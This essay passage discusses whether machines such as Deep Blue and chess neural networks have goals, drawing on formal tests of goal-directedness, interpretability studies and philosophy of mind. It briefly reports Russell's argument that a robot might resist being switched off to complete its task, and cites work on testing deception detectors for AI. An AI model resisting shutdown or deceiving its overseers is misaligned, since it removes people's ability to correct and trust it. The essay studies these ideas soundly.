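In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second, using a minimax search similar to Samuel's but much faster. Many commentators concluded that it had shown no intelligence because it had only searched blindly.

Drew McDermott, who later defended the lookup table, disagreed in The New York Times that month. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. But he accepted that Deep Blue had very little intelligence, because it was so narrow that it could not even discuss the game it had just won.

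In The New York Review of Books in 1999, Searle adapted his Chinese room so that the symbols stood for chess positions. The man inside could win games without understanding any chess, and Searle thought the same was true of Deep Blue. After playing an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, Kasparov wrote in Time that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. In 2010 he wrote that the later version, which beat him, was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is.

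Kasparov's change of mind looks like an example of the AI effect, but he had a reasonable point. People had hoped that a champion chess computer would think like a person, with creativity and intuition, and Deep Blue won by calculating instead. Its speed of 200 million positions a second helps explain how it could play so well without being able to do much else, but doesn't show that it was not good at chess. Dennett took a similar view to McDermott's. According to Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007), he thought that if a machine can do a task, it is irrelevant that people do it by another method.

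None of this is evidence that Deep Blue lacked a goal. Whatever move Kasparov played, Deep Blue looked for a reply that would lead to a win. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Like Samuel's checkers program, Deep Blue was harmless.

### Playing chess or only searching a tree

People who say that a machine "isn't playing chess, it's just searching a tree" assume that it can't be doing both. Cleo Nardo, who writes about AI safety, has proposed that if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which one a machine is "really" doing. Nardo uses "reduce" in the computer science sense, in which task X reduces to task Y if anyone with a machine that does Y could use it to do X with little extra work. This is different from the sense in which heat reduces to the motion of molecules.

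Suppose one box outputs a best move for any chess position, and another outputs the result of perfect play from any position. Someone with the second box can choose a move by running it on the position after each legal move, usually a few dozen, and picking the move with the best result. Someone with the first box can find the result by having it play both sides to the end. Since each box can be used for the other's task, it seems pointless to ask which task one of them is "really" doing.

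But the criterion doesn't cover many of the claims people argue about. A machine that searches the tree of moves well enough can play chess, but a grandmaster can't score 200 million positions, so the reduction works in only one direction. Similarly, a machine that multiplies matrices can play chess only if someone supplies the right numbers, and finding those numbers takes most of the effort. A simpler answer to "it's just searching a tree" is that searching is how Deep Blue played chess, much as switching voltages is how a calculator adds.

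A reader of Nardo's proposal objected that two tasks rarely reduce to each other exactly, and that a partial match can fail in unfamiliar situations. For example, a video game engine can use shortcuts to draw convincing light and shadow, but it may draw a room full of mirrors very inaccurately. In chess, winning pieces and winning games usually require the same moves. But a program that only counts pieces will not give up its queen to force checkmate five moves later, so an opponent who thinks it is trying to win will misjudge it.

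Nardo replied that every description fails somewhere, since even a computer that multiplies matrices would not do so inside the sun's corona. This is true, but nobody runs a computer there, and chances to sacrifice a queen come up in ordinary games. The objection Nardo was answering therefore seems right, and people who want to predict what a machine will do in a new situation have good reason to ask which of two similar tasks it is doing.

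Nardo also pointed out that warnings about dangerous AI don't depend on the criterion, because anyone can restate them in terms of the mechanism. Instead of saying "the program wants your queen", we could say that it gives higher scores to positions in which you have no queen and picks moves that lead to high scores. You lose the queen whichever description we use.

### Formal tests for goals

Some researchers have tried to turn the intentional stance into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. If the system is a device, a rule links what it senses to what it does. If it is an agent, it has a goal and mostly takes the best action for reaching it. They gave the two explanations equal odds at the start and used Bayes' rule:

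P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D).

Here A is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over the possible goals, and D is the probability of those actions if the system is a device, averaged over the possible rules.

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 900 to 1. In another run, it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. The odds still favoured an agent, by nearly 100,000 to 1, because a simple set of reactions was very unlikely to take it there.

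Orseau and colleagues regard the result as partly subjective, since it depends on what the observer already knows and which explanations she considers. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". They contrast it with the Go program AlphaGo, which has a neural network that can choose strong moves without search. A mechanical description of that network would be an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

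Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that this test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water effectively, so the test might count it as an agent. They proposed instead that agents are systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would not adapt if someone widened the pipe. But if a mouse has learned that the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and an experimenter changes this to 10%, the mouse will start going left once it has found this out.

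Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same of most programs that stop learning after training. The robot vacuum cleaner that goes round a chair might not qualify either, because it would not adapt if someone swapped the wires to its wheels. Their definition is stricter than the ordinary one. A system that doesn't meet it can still be dangerous, as a heat-seeking missile is, but it is less likely to cope if the world changes.

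### Ten moves and a table

A small example shows why tests of this kind need new situations. Suppose that a program faces ten chess positions with two legal moves in each, and that it picks the better move nine times. If it is trying to win and gets each move right with probability 0.9, the probability of this exact series of moves is:

0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039.

If it chooses at random, the probability is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098. The moves therefore favour the goal over chance by about 40 to 1.

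A table of the ten moves the program made fits even better than the goal does, because it gives those moves a probability of 1, which is about 26 times higher. But anyone could write such a table afterwards for any ten moves, including random ones. Before the program played, there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible tables, and someone who considered them all equally likely would have predicted the moves no better than chance.

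People can also invent goals to fit whatever a system did, such as making exactly the ten moves it made. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, deal with this by looking for goals about outcomes, such as a mouse getting cheese, rather than the system's own actions. They measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance. A mouse that chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, while one that always does so scores 0.69.

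Now suppose that an experimenter adds a piece to each of the ten boards, so that the other move becomes the better one. If the program works from a table that ignores the new piece, it should repeat its old moves. Let the table also be wrong 10% of the time, to make the comparison fair. If the program picks the better move on nine of the new boards, the odds in favour of the goal are:

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.1⁹ × 0.9) = 9⁸ ≈ 43 million to 1.

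If it repeats its old moves instead, the odds strongly favour the table. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, recommend this kind of test for deception. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps doing this when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. (No such test could expose a table like Block's, which would have the right entry for every new board too.)

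A system may also fail a test because it lacks the ability, not the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured whether models use the abilities they have, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model find its way through small mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, as we would expect if it was pursuing the exit. But when they put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys matter in many games. They also decoded a rough map of the maze from the model's internal numbers. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate,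 so many of its failures may have come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the exit.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask how a test could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also questions whether we can, in principle, separate agents from non-agents. These are good reasons not to trust a single score for goal-directedness. But a chess player can defend her king without knowing whether her opponent wants to win or to win quickly, because an opponent with either goal would play very differently from one who moves at random.

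### Looking ahead inside a chess network

Deep Blue's engineers wrote its search themselves, so they knew it looked ahead. It is harder to tell whether the network in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, also does. Leela normally combines the network with a search program, but the network can also choose a move by itself in a single pass through 15 layers of arithmetic. Used this way, it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It might play this well without looking ahead, by using a large collection of rules of thumb, such as a preference for attacking two pieces at once.

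Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs that the network also considers future moves. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's move before White has moved the knight.

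At each layer, the network stores a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. For every puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board with a different best move. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced one square's numbers with those from the altered board. The effect was unusually large when they did this to the square where White's second move would land. In the tenth layer, the average effect was enough to cut a 50% probability of the right first move to 13%. The researchers also took the largest effect in each puzzle from the remaining squares, leaving out the altered square and the landing squares of White's two moves. On average, that effect would cut a 50% probability only to about 37%.

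The researchers also found that one of the network's attention heads, which pass information between squares, often carries information from the landing square of White's second move back to that of the first. They set to zero the single number that controls this link, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was enough to cut a 50% probability of the right move to 18% or less. They also trained a simple program to read White's second move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time. The same method was right only 15% of the time on a network with random weights, so the simple program was not solving the puzzles by itself.

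This is strong evidence of planning, at least in these puzzles, because the network chooses a first move partly for what that move makes possible later. The description "it only multiplies matrices" is true, but nobody could determine from it whether the network plans. Jenner and colleagues found out by working out what some of the numbers represented and checking that changing them changed the move. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they did not work out its full method or test whether it compares different lines of play.

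Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, addressed that last question and found evidence that the network considers alternative lines. When he disrupted the squares that mattered for one of two lines, the network often switched to the other. He also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' turns, though these were much fainter than traces of the third.

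A network can plan this way without meeting the stricter definition of an agent. If the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game, the network would presumably keep playing for checkmate until someone retrained it. But it adapts its moves to each new position, so it is goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

Finding the network's plan is still not enough to predict its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have chosen at each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which it had the right answer partway through but then played something else. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and although the look-ahead was working as usual, the last layers shifted towards safer play. When the researchers adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats,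 it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000, the same change led it to solve 519 more puzzles but fail 129 that it had previously got right. Someone who had found only the look-ahead would have wrongly expected the network to play the winning sacrifice in thousands of positions.

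## The human brain described as a machine

A physiologist could describe a woman playing against a chess program much as an engineer describes the program. Light from the screen changes the voltage across cells in her eyes. When a neuron further along receives enough input, channels open in its membrane, sodium ions rush in, and a pulse runs down the cell and releases chemicals that make other neurons more or less likely to fire. After a vast number of these steps, none of which by itself involves wanting to win, some muscles contract and her hand moves her queen to safety.

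If a complete description in physical steps ruled out intelligence and goals, humans would have neither. This is the brain comparison, which runs:

1. Everything a human brain does consists of physical steps, none of which involves understanding or wanting anything.
2. Humans are intelligent and pursue goals.
3. So a system that consists entirely of such steps can be intelligent and pursue goals.

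Someone who thinks that a mechanistic description of a machine rules out a mind can respond to the comparison with the brain in three ways. She can accept that humans have no beliefs or goals either, give up her claim, or name a difference between brains and machines and explain why it matters. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that anyone who still calls a program's beliefs superfluous must either say the same of human beliefs or explain why the two cases differ.

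Nobody has a complete description of a human brain, which contains about 86 billion neurons. The comparison requires only that the brain could in principle be accurately described as a machine. The evidence for that is good but indirect. Anaesthetics, strokes and electrical stimulation change what people think and do, and nobody has found a neuron that violates the laws of physics.

The argument shows only that a mechanism can have a mind, not that any particular machine has one. A liver also works through physical processes, and it doesn't think. Saying that brains are "just electrical signals" answers one objection to calling a chatbot intelligent, but it gives no reason to believe that the chatbot is intelligent.

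The comparison with the brain works best against broad descriptions of an algorithm. The brain is a counterexample to the claim that nothing made of physical steps can think. If a critic claims only that multiplying matrices isn't enough for thinking, she can reply that brains do something else, but she then has to explain what is wrong with matrices in particular. The comparison doesn't answer the argument that ELIZA's rules show it isn't intelligent, because those rules ignore the word "not", which human brains usually take into account.

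### Churchland's case against beliefs

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that humans probably have no beliefs or desires, a view called eliminative materialism. He said that when we explain what people do by what they believe and want, we are using a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology, and that this theory could be false. In his view, it explained almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how someone can hit a moving car with a snowball. It had also hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and it showed little sign of fitting in with the rest of science. He expected neuroscience to replace it, and scientists to abandon the idea of beliefs as they had abandoned phlogiston.

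Churchland argued that people have no beliefs because he thought folk psychology had done badly and was unlikely to match what neuroscientists found in the brain, not simply because neurons explain what people do. If it had done well and neuroscientists had found states that matched it, beliefs would have been reduced to brain states, much as heat was reduced to molecular motion. His argument therefore can't be applied to a program just because the program is mechanical. It also doesn't count against intelligence, since Churchland thought that brains were extremely capable and that "belief" was a bad word for what went on inside them. His view wouldn't make anyone safer either, since a man with a knife is just as dangerous if science describes his state without the word "desire".

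Some critics accuse eliminative materialists of contradicting themselves, since they seem to believe that there are no beliefs. Churchland answered with a parody in which someone says that living things contain no vital spirit, and a critic replies that a speaker without vital spirit would be dead, so the statement must be meaningless. The critic's reply assumes that life requires vital spirit, which is the theory in dispute.

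Jerry Fodor's better objection was that folk psychology works. If a friend says on the phone that she will be at the airport at three on Thursday, you can predict where her body will be days later from a few sounds. No neuroscientist could do this from a scan. Folk psychology also covers new situations, since you can predict that she will probably take a taxi if her train is cancelled. This success doesn't prove that beliefs exist, because navigators also succeeded by using a sphere of stars that doesn't exist, but it is a better record than Churchland allowed.

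Churchland may still be right about parts of the theory, but his view would apply equally to people and programs. A consistent eliminativist who says that a chess program doesn't really want your queen must say the same about a human opponent.

### Pain in an octopus and a peg in a hole

Many philosophers think a mental description of a person and a physical one can both be true. In the 1950s U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart argued that sensations are brain processes, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. On this identity theory, an account of someone's neurons doesn't contradict an account of her pain, because both describe the same thing.

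Under the identity theory, a physical description of the brain does not show that humans lack minds, but the theory may imply that machines cannot have them. In philosophers' standard example, pain is the firing of nerve cells called C-fibres. If that were exactly what pain is, nothing without C-fibres could feel pain, however it behaved. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that the theory would exclude too much. An octopus has a nervous system very unlike ours, and if it can feel pain, the identity theorist has to find one physical state that mammals and octopuses are both in whenever they feel pain and never otherwise. Putnam thought it much more likely that different physical states can serve the same function, an idea called multiple realisability. For example, a calculator and a child with a pencil can both do addition.

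Putnam instead proposed functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role. Damage to the body typically causes pain, and pain causes a creature to pull away, attend to the injury and avoid the same thing next time. Under this theory, whatever plays that role is pain, whether it consists of neurons or something else. Likewise, a machine can have a goal if something inside it plays the role of one.

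Functionalism doesn't imply that every program has a mind. ELIZA can print that it is sorry to hear a user is unhappy, but nothing in the program plays the role of sorrow by making it gentler or leading it to ask what went wrong. A functionalist who has read the script can therefore deny that ELIZA feels sorrow because the mechanism lacks the right causes and effects, not because it is made of simple steps.

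Putnam used a wooden peg to explain why a description at the lowest level can miss something. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. A cubical peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side passes through the square hole but not the round one, because its cross-section is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. In principle, a physicist could deduce the same result by calculating the path of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this was a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it hid the relevant facts, which are that the peg and the board are rigid and the peg is too wide for the round hole. A steel peg in a plastic board would behave the same way.

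The philosopher Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that the particle account does explain why this peg stuck. It is more detailed but less general than the account based on shapes, and which we prefer depends on what we want to know. That seems right about a single peg. Someone who attributes goals to a program needs no more than this, since on Sober's view neither explanation rules out the other.

In 1988, after giving up functionalism, Putnam raised a problem for it. With enough freedom to label a rock's changing physical states, someone could match them to the steps of any simple program. If running the right program were enough for a mind, rocks might have minds. David Chalmers and others answered that the match must also cover what the system would have done with different inputs, and a rock has no state that would have produced a suitable chess move for a different board. The tests for chess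 programs depend on the same requirement, since they involve changing the board and checking whether the move changes.

### Kim's causal exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim thought that saying "both descriptions are true" hid a difficulty. He developed his causal exclusion argument over several decades, including in a 1998 book, *Mind in a Physical World*. Suppose that a thirsty woman reaches for a glass of water. Each of these statements seems plausible:

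1. Her wanting water causes her arm to move.
2. Her arm's movement has a physical cause, a pattern of firing in her brain, which is sufficient for it.
3. Her wanting water is not the same thing as that pattern of firing.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else at the same time causes it too, unless the event is overdetermined.
5. Her arm's movement is not overdetermined.

An event is overdetermined when it has two separate causes, each enough to produce it alone, as when two bullets hit a man's heart at the same moment. Statements 2 to 5 together imply that her wanting had no effect, so at least one of the five is false.

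Rejecting statement 1 means accepting that nobody has ever drunk because they were thirsty. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Fodor as saying that if wanting does not literally cause reaching, "it's the end of the world". Statement 2 follows from the causal closure of physics, the principle that any physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. (If physics involves chance, the principle must instead be that physical causes fix the event's probability.) Physiologists can trace a movement back through the muscles and spinal cord to the brain without finding a gap for a non-physical cause to fill, though they have not traced every step within the brain.

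Multiple realisability seems to establish statement 3. An octopus could want food with a quite different pattern of neural firing from a human's. Statement 5 is plausible because it would be a strange coincidence if two independent causes happened to produce the same action every time anyone acted. Statement 4 looks like common sense in a murder trial. If poison was enough to kill the victim and did kill him, the jury would question whether an alleged stabbing had anything to do with his death.

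Kim gave up statement 3 for beliefs and desires. He thought we could define each belief or desire by its causal role, find out what plays that role in a given kind of creature, and identify the belief or desire with whatever plays it. He doubted that anyone could do the same for the way conscious experiences feel. His argument resembles the superfluity argument, but he used it to force a choice between reducing a mental state to something physical and admitting that the state causes nothing. He did not use it to show that people lack goals.

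If a goal is whatever plays the role of wanting something, then a program's goals can cause its behavior. Deep Blue scored positions and searched for moves that led to high scores, and this combination played the role of wanting to win. The combination caused Deep Blue's moves, so if the goal is that combination, the goal caused them too. An engineer who explains the moves by pointing to the scoring and the search is therefore describing the goal, and the explanation doesn't make the goal redundant.

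Kim's critics also objected that his argument would prove too much. Tyres, storms and calculators all consist of particles, which seem sufficient to cause whatever happens next. If that meant wanting something had no effects, it might also mean a calculator's addition had none. Ned Block, who invented the conversing lookup table, added that physicists might never find a bottom level, in which case causal power would "drain away". Kim answered that a large object can have properties that its parts lack, such as its total weight, and that these have effects of their own. That would let a storm have effects, but it is hard to see why the overall organisation of a brain or a program couldn't have them too.

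### Two causes that do not compete

One reply is to accept a harmless kind of overdetermination. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, many philosophers prefer this to denying that wants cause actions. The comparison with the two bullets is misleading because either bullet could have missed while the other hit, whereas the woman's brain could not have been in that state without her wanting water. There is therefore no coincidence to explain.

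For a program, this means that the voltages and the goal can both cause the same move. Someone who says the voltages caused the move is right, but hasn't shown that the goal didn't also cause it. However, we can't use this reply to determine which programs have goals. Someone could equally claim that a pocket calculator's voltages and its loneliness jointly produce the number 13, and we would need a different argument to refute them.

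Stephen Yablo gave a more selective reply in 1992. He proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means that it includes enough to bring the effect about and no irrelevant detail. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at anything red, and she pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient to make her peck, but she would have pecked at a crimson one too, so its redness seems a better candidate for the cause. Similarly, the woman would still have reached for the glass if a few of her neurons had fired a millisecond later, so her wanting water is more proportional to the reaching than the exact pattern of firing is.

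If a chess program would still have saved its queen on different chips or after a rewrite of its code, its goal is also a more proportional cause of the move than its voltages are. Sometimes the mechanical description is the more proportional one. A shop door responds to dogs as well as customers, so the cause is that something moved, not that the door recognised a customer.

Proportionality may be too strict an account of causes in general. If a man swallows twice the fatal dose of a poison, it seems odd to deny that the double dose killed him. Perhaps Yablo described what makes an explanation good rather than what makes something a cause. That weakens his answer to Kim, but proportionality is still a useful rule for choosing between descriptions of a program.

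According to James Woodward's theory of causation, roughly, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, and would do so only through the first. If someone tells the woman that the glass contains seawater, she stops wanting to drink it and doesn't reach for it. On this theory, her wanting is a cause because changing it changes what she does.

Michael Baumgartner objected that an experimenter can't change what a person wants without also changing her neurons, so the experiment can't show whether the want or the neurons made the difference. Woodward replied that we shouldn't require the experimenter to hold the neurons fixed, because what she wants depends on them and no possible experiment could do it. We don't require this elsewhere. A cook can't raise an oven's temperature without changing how the air molecules move, yet the higher temperature still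 cooks the food faster.

This reply is the most useful for programs because it gives researchers an experiment to run. When Jenner and colleagues altered what a chess network had stored about a later move, its choice of first move got worse. On Woodward's theory, this is evidence that the network's representation of the later move was a cause of its first choice. If a program behaved the same however researchers changed the numbers thought to represent a goal, that would be evidence against the claim that the goal was driving its behavior.

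### Souls, metabolism, ancestors and bodies

Critics who say that humans have minds but machines don't need to identify a relevant difference between them. René Descartes proposed an immaterial soul. He thought that the human body was a machine and that animals were only machines, but that human thought belonged to a soul without parts or size. If he was right, the brain comparison fails, because humans are not examples of mechanisms with minds. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him in 1643 how something that takes up no space could move a body, and he never gave a satisfactory answer. A soul that moved the body would also have to violate the causal closure of physics somewhere in the brain, and nobody has observed such a violation.

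Descartes thought a machine's lack of a soul mattered to its intelligence as well as its consciousness. In 1637 he wrote that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to respond to the meaning of whatever people said to it. Language models now do this, so lacking a soul does not impose the limit he predicted. A dualist can still say that only souls have experiences. She would then have to explain how she knows which things have souls, since Turing pointed out in 1950 that an all-powerful God could presumably give one to a machine. Having a soul has no direct bearing on whether something is dangerous, because a guided missile is dangerous without one.

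Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, has proposed that the relevant difference is life. Living cells continually take in energy and rebuild themselves, and they die if they stop. Seth thinks that a brain's most basic task is to help keep the body alive by predicting and controlling things such as heart rate and blood chemistry, and that emotions and the sense of being a self grow out of this. An engineer can move a program from one ordinary computer to another, but Seth doubts that anyone could separate what a brain does so cleanly from what it is made of. His proposal partly specifies the causal powers that Searle left unspecified.

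Seth's proposal is about consciousness, which he distinguishes sharply from intelligence, and he allows that a machine might be intelligent without being conscious. There is little evidence for or against the proposal. Everything that people confidently regard as conscious is alive, but it also has a nervous system and evolved on Earth, so these examples don't show which of these features matters. Some philosophers hold that only a living thing has goals of its own, because only a living thing has something to lose. That may be true in one sense of "goal", but a heat-seeking missile has no metabolism and still turns when its target turns. Lacking a metabolism could even make a machine more dangerous, because a program doesn't need food or sleep and its owner can copy it in seconds.

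An appeal to evolutionary history differs from the other proposals because it concerns where a system came from rather than what it is like now. Ruth Millikan argued that hearts are for pumping because hearts that pumped helped our ancestors survive, and that thoughts get their content from history in a similar way. Donald Davidson tested views of this kind with a story he published in 1987. Lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by chance, rearranges a dead tree into an exact copy of his body. The copy walks home and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it has no thoughts, because it has never learned any words or met any of the people it greets.

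Many people find this hard to accept. Even if it is true, the copy would score the same as Davidson on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and would avoid puddles on the way home, and a tiger made by the same lightning would still bite. A creature's history could at most settle whether it has real thoughts or goals in a demanding sense. History also may not separate people from trained machines such as Samuel's checkers program, since training keeps the settings that work and changes the rest.

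A system's history is also relevant to danger because it is evidence about what the system is likely to pursue. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that humans seek power over one another because evolution rewarded it, and that machines need not share this drive because nobody has to breed them in competition. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that every intelligent machine will want to dominate, but it doesn't show that machines won't resist us for other reasons. Stuart Russell has pointed out that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off. Staying on could therefore help it do its task, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

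The last of the common proposals is a body. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the argument that a program can't feel pain because it has no body, even if it treats something people call "pain" as a penalty in a game. They grant that language models have no bodies, but point out that cognitive scientists still dispute whether consciousness requires one. Someone who thinks a program might be conscious therefore doesn't have to accept the premise that it does.

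The argument that intelligence or goals require a working body is weaker. After a stroke in 1995, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except his left eyelid, and he dictated a book by blinking. His case shows that someone can think and carry out a long plan with almost no movement. It doesn't show that a mind could develop without a body, because his brain still received signals from his body and he had spent 43 years using it. A system needs some way to affect things to be dangerous, but it doesn't need limbs, as the damage done by Knight Capital's trading software shows.

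### How people react to descriptions of neurons

Samuel thought that anyone who saw human action as mechanical must treat the will as an illusion. Ordinary people often react similarly, and a series of experiments suggests why. Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, asked students at Georgia State University to imagine a planet called Erta, whose inhabitants look, talk and behave much like us. In every version of the story, Ertan scientists had discovered that earlier events completely caused every decision.

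The students read one of two versions. In one, neuroscientists had found that chemical reactions and neural processes in the brain completely cause every decision, and that genes and the physical environment completely cause those processes. In the other, psychologists had found that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause every decision, and that genes and upbringing completely cause those thoughts, desires and plans. The students then said whether Ertans could act of their own free will and whether they deserved credit or blame.

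| What causes the Ertans' decisions | They can act of their own free will | They deserve credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Neural processes | 18% (4 of 22) | 19% (4 of 21) |
| Thoughts, desires and plans | 72% (18 of 25) | 77% (17 of 22) |

If thoughts and plans are brain processes, both stories could be true of the same Ertans. But most students who read about neurons denied that the Ertans were free, and most who read about thoughts did not.

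The sample was small, and Nahmias counted only students who had never taken a college philosophy course and who passed a comprehension check on the story. About a third of those who read the neural version failed the check, and 75% of those who failed said the Ertans had free will. Counting them would raise the figure for that version from 18% to roughly 37%. The figure for the psychological version would fall only slightly, since 64% of its readers who failed the check also said yes. The gap between the versions would shrink but remain large.

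In 2007 Nahmias, D. Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran repeated the comparison with 1,124 undergraduates and replicated the earlier result, according to *Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (Cova and Kitano, 2014). Nahmias later wrote in *Is Free Will an Illusion?* that most people in the study did not think complete causation ruled out free will and responsibility when the causes included thoughts and desires, but most did see a threat when the causes were neural and chemical.

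Nahmias's explanation is that people take the neural description to mean that the Ertans' thoughts and desires make no difference to what they do, which he calls "bypassing". The description only leaves thoughts out, but many readers seem to conclude that thoughts have no effect. In Kim's terms, they reject the claim that wanting causes reaching as soon as someone mentions the neurons, without considering whether the wanting and the neural activity might be the same thing.

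In *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will* (2010), Nahmias and Murray tested this explanation on other stories. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe had described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including a man's decision to have French fries. When they asked in general whether anyone in that universe could be morally responsible, 86% of people said no. When they described a man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children, 72% held him fully responsible.

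Nahmias and Murray gave 249 people general and specific versions of this story and of another, in which a universe keeps restarting and everything happens the same way each time. They asked about blame, free will and whether the mental states of people in the stories had any effect on what those people did. Cova and Kitano report that participants who denied free will were far more likely to think that mental states had no effect. This misreading was more common with Nichols and Knobe's universe and when the question was general. A story about a particular man who wants something and acts on it may remind readers that what he wants affects what he does.

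The correlation doesn't prove that the misreading came first. Someone who believes that a real decision can't have complete causes would say that decisions have no effect in such a universe, because she thinks nobody there makes any. Her answer would come from a firm view about free will, not from confusion about the story. *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, also criticises researchers who keep adjusting their materials until people give answers that philosophers find more respectable. Both complaints are fair, but neither explains why replacing "neural processes" with "thoughts, desires and plans" makes such a large difference.

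A psychological explanation may affect judgments of responsibility in the same way as a neural one. In a 2009 study by Felipe De Brigard and colleagues, a man named Dennis punches a jogger because of an illness that makes him uncontrollably aggressive. Some of the 60 students read that the illness was psychological and others that it was neurological. On a scale from 1 to 7, both groups rated his responsibility at 3.8 on average. Cova and Kitano suggest that people treated both illnesses as mechanisms, because neither explanation gave Dennis's reasons for the punch. If so, calling a cause psychological doesn't lead people to hold someone more responsible unless the explanation includes something the person wanted or thought.

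Predicting behavior from the brain doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make people reject free will either. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* reports that people who read a detailed account of an imaginary brain scanner mostly did not respond as if it ruled out free will. In an earlier study, Nahmias and other colleagues described a supercomputer that predicts a bank robbery twenty years before the robber's birth. Of the 21 people they asked, 76% said that he robbed the bank of his own free will.

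These experiments are about human freedom and blame rather than intelligence or danger, so they can't show that a particular program has goals. But they suggest that a mechanistic description can be persuasive because of what listeners assume beyond it. Someone who hears that a program only multiplies matrices may take this to mean that nothing in it represents a goal or affects what it does. That might be true, but the listener would have to examine the program's workings to find out.

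Nahmias also ran a pilot study in which 152 people read about the same invented experiment with different commentary. In the experiment, a brain scanner predicted with 70% accuracy which psychology course, if any, a student would choose. Some people read the headline "Neuroscientists Discover that Free Will is an Illusion" and a scientist's remark that we are like spectators at a play, and 63% of them thought the experiment was evidence against free will. Others read the headline "Neuroscientists Discover How Free Will Works" and a remark that the scans helped explain deliberation and self-control. In this group, 16% thought the experiment was evidence against free will and 68% thought it was evidence for it.

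## Neural networks whose computations have been worked out

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and multiplies them by grids of numbers, called matrices, with a few simple operations in between, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The numbers in the matrices, called weights, start out random, and training adjusts them to improve the network's outputs. So "it only multiplies matrices" is as true of a network before training as after it. A language model produces gibberish before training and can explain a tax form afterward, but it performs the same operations in the same order, with different weights.

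By Bayes' rule, learning a fact about a network multiplies the odds that it has some ability by:

P(fact | it has the ability) / P(fact | it lacks the ability).

Every network of this kind multiplies matrices, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis. The mathematical description fits the model equally well whether the diagnosis is accurate or ludicrous, so the description cannot help her decide whether to trust the diagnosis. The claim that no network understands anything, whatever its weights, would need a separate argument.

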